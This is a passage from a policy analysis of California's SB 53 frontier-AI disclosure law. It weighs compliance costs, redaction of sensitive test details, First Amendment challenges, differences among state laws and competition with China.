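| Highest industry figure | $815,500 | 0.16% |

SB 53 also requires a public framework, a report on each new model and a channel for whistleblowers, which the federal proposal does not. But even at ten times the highest figure, the true cost would be only 1.6% of the training bill. Existing system cards can count as the required reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), so the extra work falls mostly on companies that have published little.

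Mandatory disclosure may also make companies less candid, an effect the table leaves out. SB 53 penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company's lawyers have a reason to cut frank remarks that the law does not require, such as a researcher's doubts about a test. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should help, but a cautious lawyer may still cut them. OpenAI and Anthropic were still publishing long system cards with unflattering results in 2026, so the effect has probably been small at those two companies.

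### Small developers and open models

Fixed costs usually burden small companies most, but SB 53 exempts them from most of the work. A developer has no duties under the law if none of its models exceeds 10²⁶ training operations. At the speed assumed earlier for Grok 4's chips, reaching that threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about $139 million if a chip costs $2 an hour to rent. A university laboratory will not reach it by accident. A start-up that passes the threshold has only light duties until its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

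The duties increase sharply at that point, but few companies would limit their growth to avoid them, because the highest estimate in the table is only 0.16% of $500 million.

The threshold may become outdated. The Carnegie Endowment recounts a criticism of SB 1047 that a fixed threshold could come to cover routine development while missing smaller models that gain worrying abilities through more efficient training. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $139 million would fall to about $35 million in four years. SB 53's revenue threshold limits the damage from covering too many companies, but does nothing about dangerous models that the law misses. These problems are a good reason to update the threshold, but not to abandon disclosure. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) recommends such an update.

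Disclosure creates a different problem for developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. If Larkfield offers Heron only through its own website, it can publish the weakness the outside tester found and repair it for every user. If it releases the weights, it cannot repair copies people have already downloaded, so the published weakness stays useful to attackers. However, anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so attackers learn little from a report that they are weak, while everyone else learns what the model can do without them. Outsiders can also rerun many of the developer's tests on an open model, which makes a false report easier to expose.

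A start-up that adapts someone else's open model stays outside SB 53 unless its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations.

### What a report should leave out

Some test details are dangerous to publish, and others would save a competitor months of work. In most cases a company can publish something less sensitive that still lets readers judge the result.

| Sensitive detail | Who could use it | What the company could publish instead |
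|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeat the safeguards | Attackers | The success rate and the number of attempts |
| Unrepaired software flaws that the model found | Attackers | The number of flaws, with details after repair |
| Laboratory steps that the model got right | People trying to make weapons | The score, the experts' score and the danger threshold |
| The test questions | Developers whose models might train on them | A few samples, and who wrote the rest |
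| Tools and instructions that improved the model's score | Attackers and competitors | A general description and the time spent |
| Progress on unreleased models | Competitors | A range, or an outsider's verdict |

Redaction works well for the first four rows. Readers can understand OpenAI's coronavirus test from Astra's score and the warning level without learning how to design a virus. Redaction works less well for the last two. For example, readers cannot easily check a company's general description of how hard it tried to raise a model's score.

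The clearest example of redaction removing the useful content from a report concerns research speed. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public could not judge whether the models had crossed a warning threshold.

Legislators could continue to allow redaction but limit its abuse by requiring an auditor to read the full version and state whether anything missing would change the conclusion, as METR did for its pilot with four developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that published safety protocols are often redacted. So the right to redact is well established, but checks on how companies use it are much less common.

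xAI has taken the commercial version of this objection to court. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, which describes the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and the data as "valuable precisely because they are not public". Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property.

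A similar claim against SB 53 would be weaker. Unlike training data, which reveals something about how a company built its model, a test score reveals what the model can do, and customers can partly discover that by using it. SB 53 also expressly allows companies to redact trade secrets.

### Is a safety report fact or opinion?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech. Few laws pass this test, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and the law to be narrowly tailored to it. Commercial speech, roughly speech connected with a sale or investment, gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a law that directly serves it without restricting much more speech than necessary.

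The test that is easiest for the state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could require lawyers who advertised no fee unless the client won to disclose that clients who lost might still owe court costs. Under this test, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it offers, if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome.

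In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court narrowed that rule. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or cheap state services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own and abortion is a controversial subject. But it said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

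The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other contested categories. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. Business groups then relied on the ruling to challenge two California climate laws (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Reply ISO Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal*, 2025).

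The Ninth Circuit decided that appeal on November 9, 2026, ruling partly for each side. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated a company's report on emissions from its own operations as commercial speech, comparing it to a product warning for investors. It also credited studies in which such mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. But it rejected requirements to report suppliers' and customers' emissions and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk.

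Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains why the risk reports failed in court. The reports required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans. The court thought this forced companies to express value-laden opinions on a contested political subject.

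The Ninth Circuit had also classed Oregon's compulsory drug-price reports as commercial speech in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). These cases suggest how the court might distinguish among SB 53's requirements.

| What the state required | Ninth Circuit's view | Closest part of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic information about a company's own drugs | Commercial speech | Test results |
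| Emissions from a company's own operations | Commercial speech, probably lawful | Test results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Emissions by suppliers and customers | Not commercial, probably unlawful | Predictions of how strangers might misuse a model |
| Climate-related financial risk reports | Not commercial, probably unlawful | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Reports on moderating contested speech | Not commercial, probably unlawful | The framework's definitions and thresholds |

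California could argue that a safety report describes the company's own product. A statement that Astra got 48.4% of laboratory questions right is as factual as an emissions figure. The company chooses its tests and thresholds, does not have to endorse the state's view of AI, and can write that it considers the risk negligible.

A challenger could answer that a risk assessment forecasts what other people might do with a model, and that the state chose the category "catastrophic risk". People disagree sharply about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, yet a developer who thinks the fear is absurd must still publish a framework about it. The climate law also had companies write their own assessments, but that did not save it.

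Supporters want mandatory AI disclosure mainly because a model may harm people who never bought it. This creates a legal difficulty, because a report written for those people is harder to connect with a sale. Summaries about internal use are even harder to connect with a sale, because the company may never sell the model. California could reply that investors and business customers also care about catastrophic risk, since a disaster could bankrupt the company.

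The factual parts of SB 53 therefore look fairly safe, but the risk assessments look vulnerable. Losing the assessments might do less damage than it seems, because specialists rely more on scores, human baselines and changes between models than on a company's conclusion. But SB 53 requires the results of those assessments, not test scores specifically, so legislators might have to rewrite it to protect the scores.

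A victory for the challengers could also lead to stricter regulation. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that California could regulate emissions directly instead of compelling risk reports. By the same logic, a state that could not make Larkfield describe the danger from Heron might still be able to make it fix the biology gap.

The climate ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so it is not final, and one of the three judges partly dissented. xAI's case is also at an early stage. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

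The climate ruling probably helps California in that appeal, since a summary of training data is also factual information about a company's own product. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announces a brief that supports the state and argues that governments need substantial freedom to require accurate product information. The institute exists to defend free speech, so its support suggests that people can take the First Amendment seriously without sharing xAI's position.

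### How far the state laws conflict

The post on Notice & Comment compares AI with pig farming. A farmer can build separate pens to meet California's rules on pork, but a developer cannot afford a separate training run for each of 50 states. This is a strong argument against state rules on how to train a model, but it does not apply to a duty to publish, because a developer can write several reports about one model.

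The number of state bills also exaggerates the problem. *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State*, by the think tank FREOPP, counts 1,561 AI-related bills in 45 states by March 2026, but they cover everything from training data to companion chatbots. CSIS's comparison includes only five current state laws and bills on frontier models.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute generally favours free markets, but Bailey calls compulsory transparency the right starting point. The largest differences are that New York requires registration and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while Illinois requires an audit. The laws do not conflict, so a developer can satisfy all three by meeting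 the strictest version of each duty.

State rules could still diverge. CSIS notes that Michigan's bill would require outside audits, while Massachusetts's would leave them optional. If two states set different rules for auditors, a company might have to pay for the same audit twice.

All three states can also let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's. Illinois can do the same for safety frameworks and audits, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. A developer that chose the federal standard and then broke it would violate state law.

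President Trump wants to replace state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order for a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, and Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. Illinois enacted its law a month later.

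The November 2026 elections made a simple override less likely. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump can veto their bills. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the veto creates an opening for light federal rules. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the differences between states will continue, but says a federal standard is possible.

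As a compromise, Congress might require disclosure nationally and limit state laws in return. Some critics of regulation already accept that trade. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* calls for Congress to override state laws, but also to make the few largest developers publish safety protocols and promptly report critical incidents. These critics mainly dispute which government should require disclosure. If Congress overrode the state disclosure laws without creating a federal duty, the public would again depend on voluntary reports.

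### Competition with China

FREOPP warns that most state bills will make it harder to build AI tools in America "while China develops more advanced technologies". How much a law slows developers depends on whether they must only publish a report or must wait for a government review. A three-day delay to finish a report would take up 4% of the time between OpenAI's two Astra releases, and a 30-day review would take up 40%. Publishing may well cause no delay, since staff can write most of the report during testing, and OpenAI published the cards for both releases on launch day.

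Disclosure could also help Chinese developers by revealing what American models can do. But they can learn much of that by using the models, and companies can redact the most sensitive details.

China's rules are stricter in one respect, because in practice a Chinese chatbot needs official clearance before its public launch at home, and no American statute requires that. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". Under the standard, companies should check that their models refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

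These rules mainly cover content, and developers send their test results to officials. The rules do not require developers to publish tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks, and they do not cover services offered only outside mainland China. Some Chinese developers publish safety results anyway. DeepSeek, for example, included safety tests in the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. But as of December 2025, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, so American developers do disclose more.

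That difference has not obviously held American developers back. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of the longest safety reports in the industry and also build the strongest models. But they have more computing power than their Chinese rivals, which could hide a small disadvantage from disclosure. Better evidence for the objection would be internal records showing that a developer postponed a launch only because its report was unfinished.
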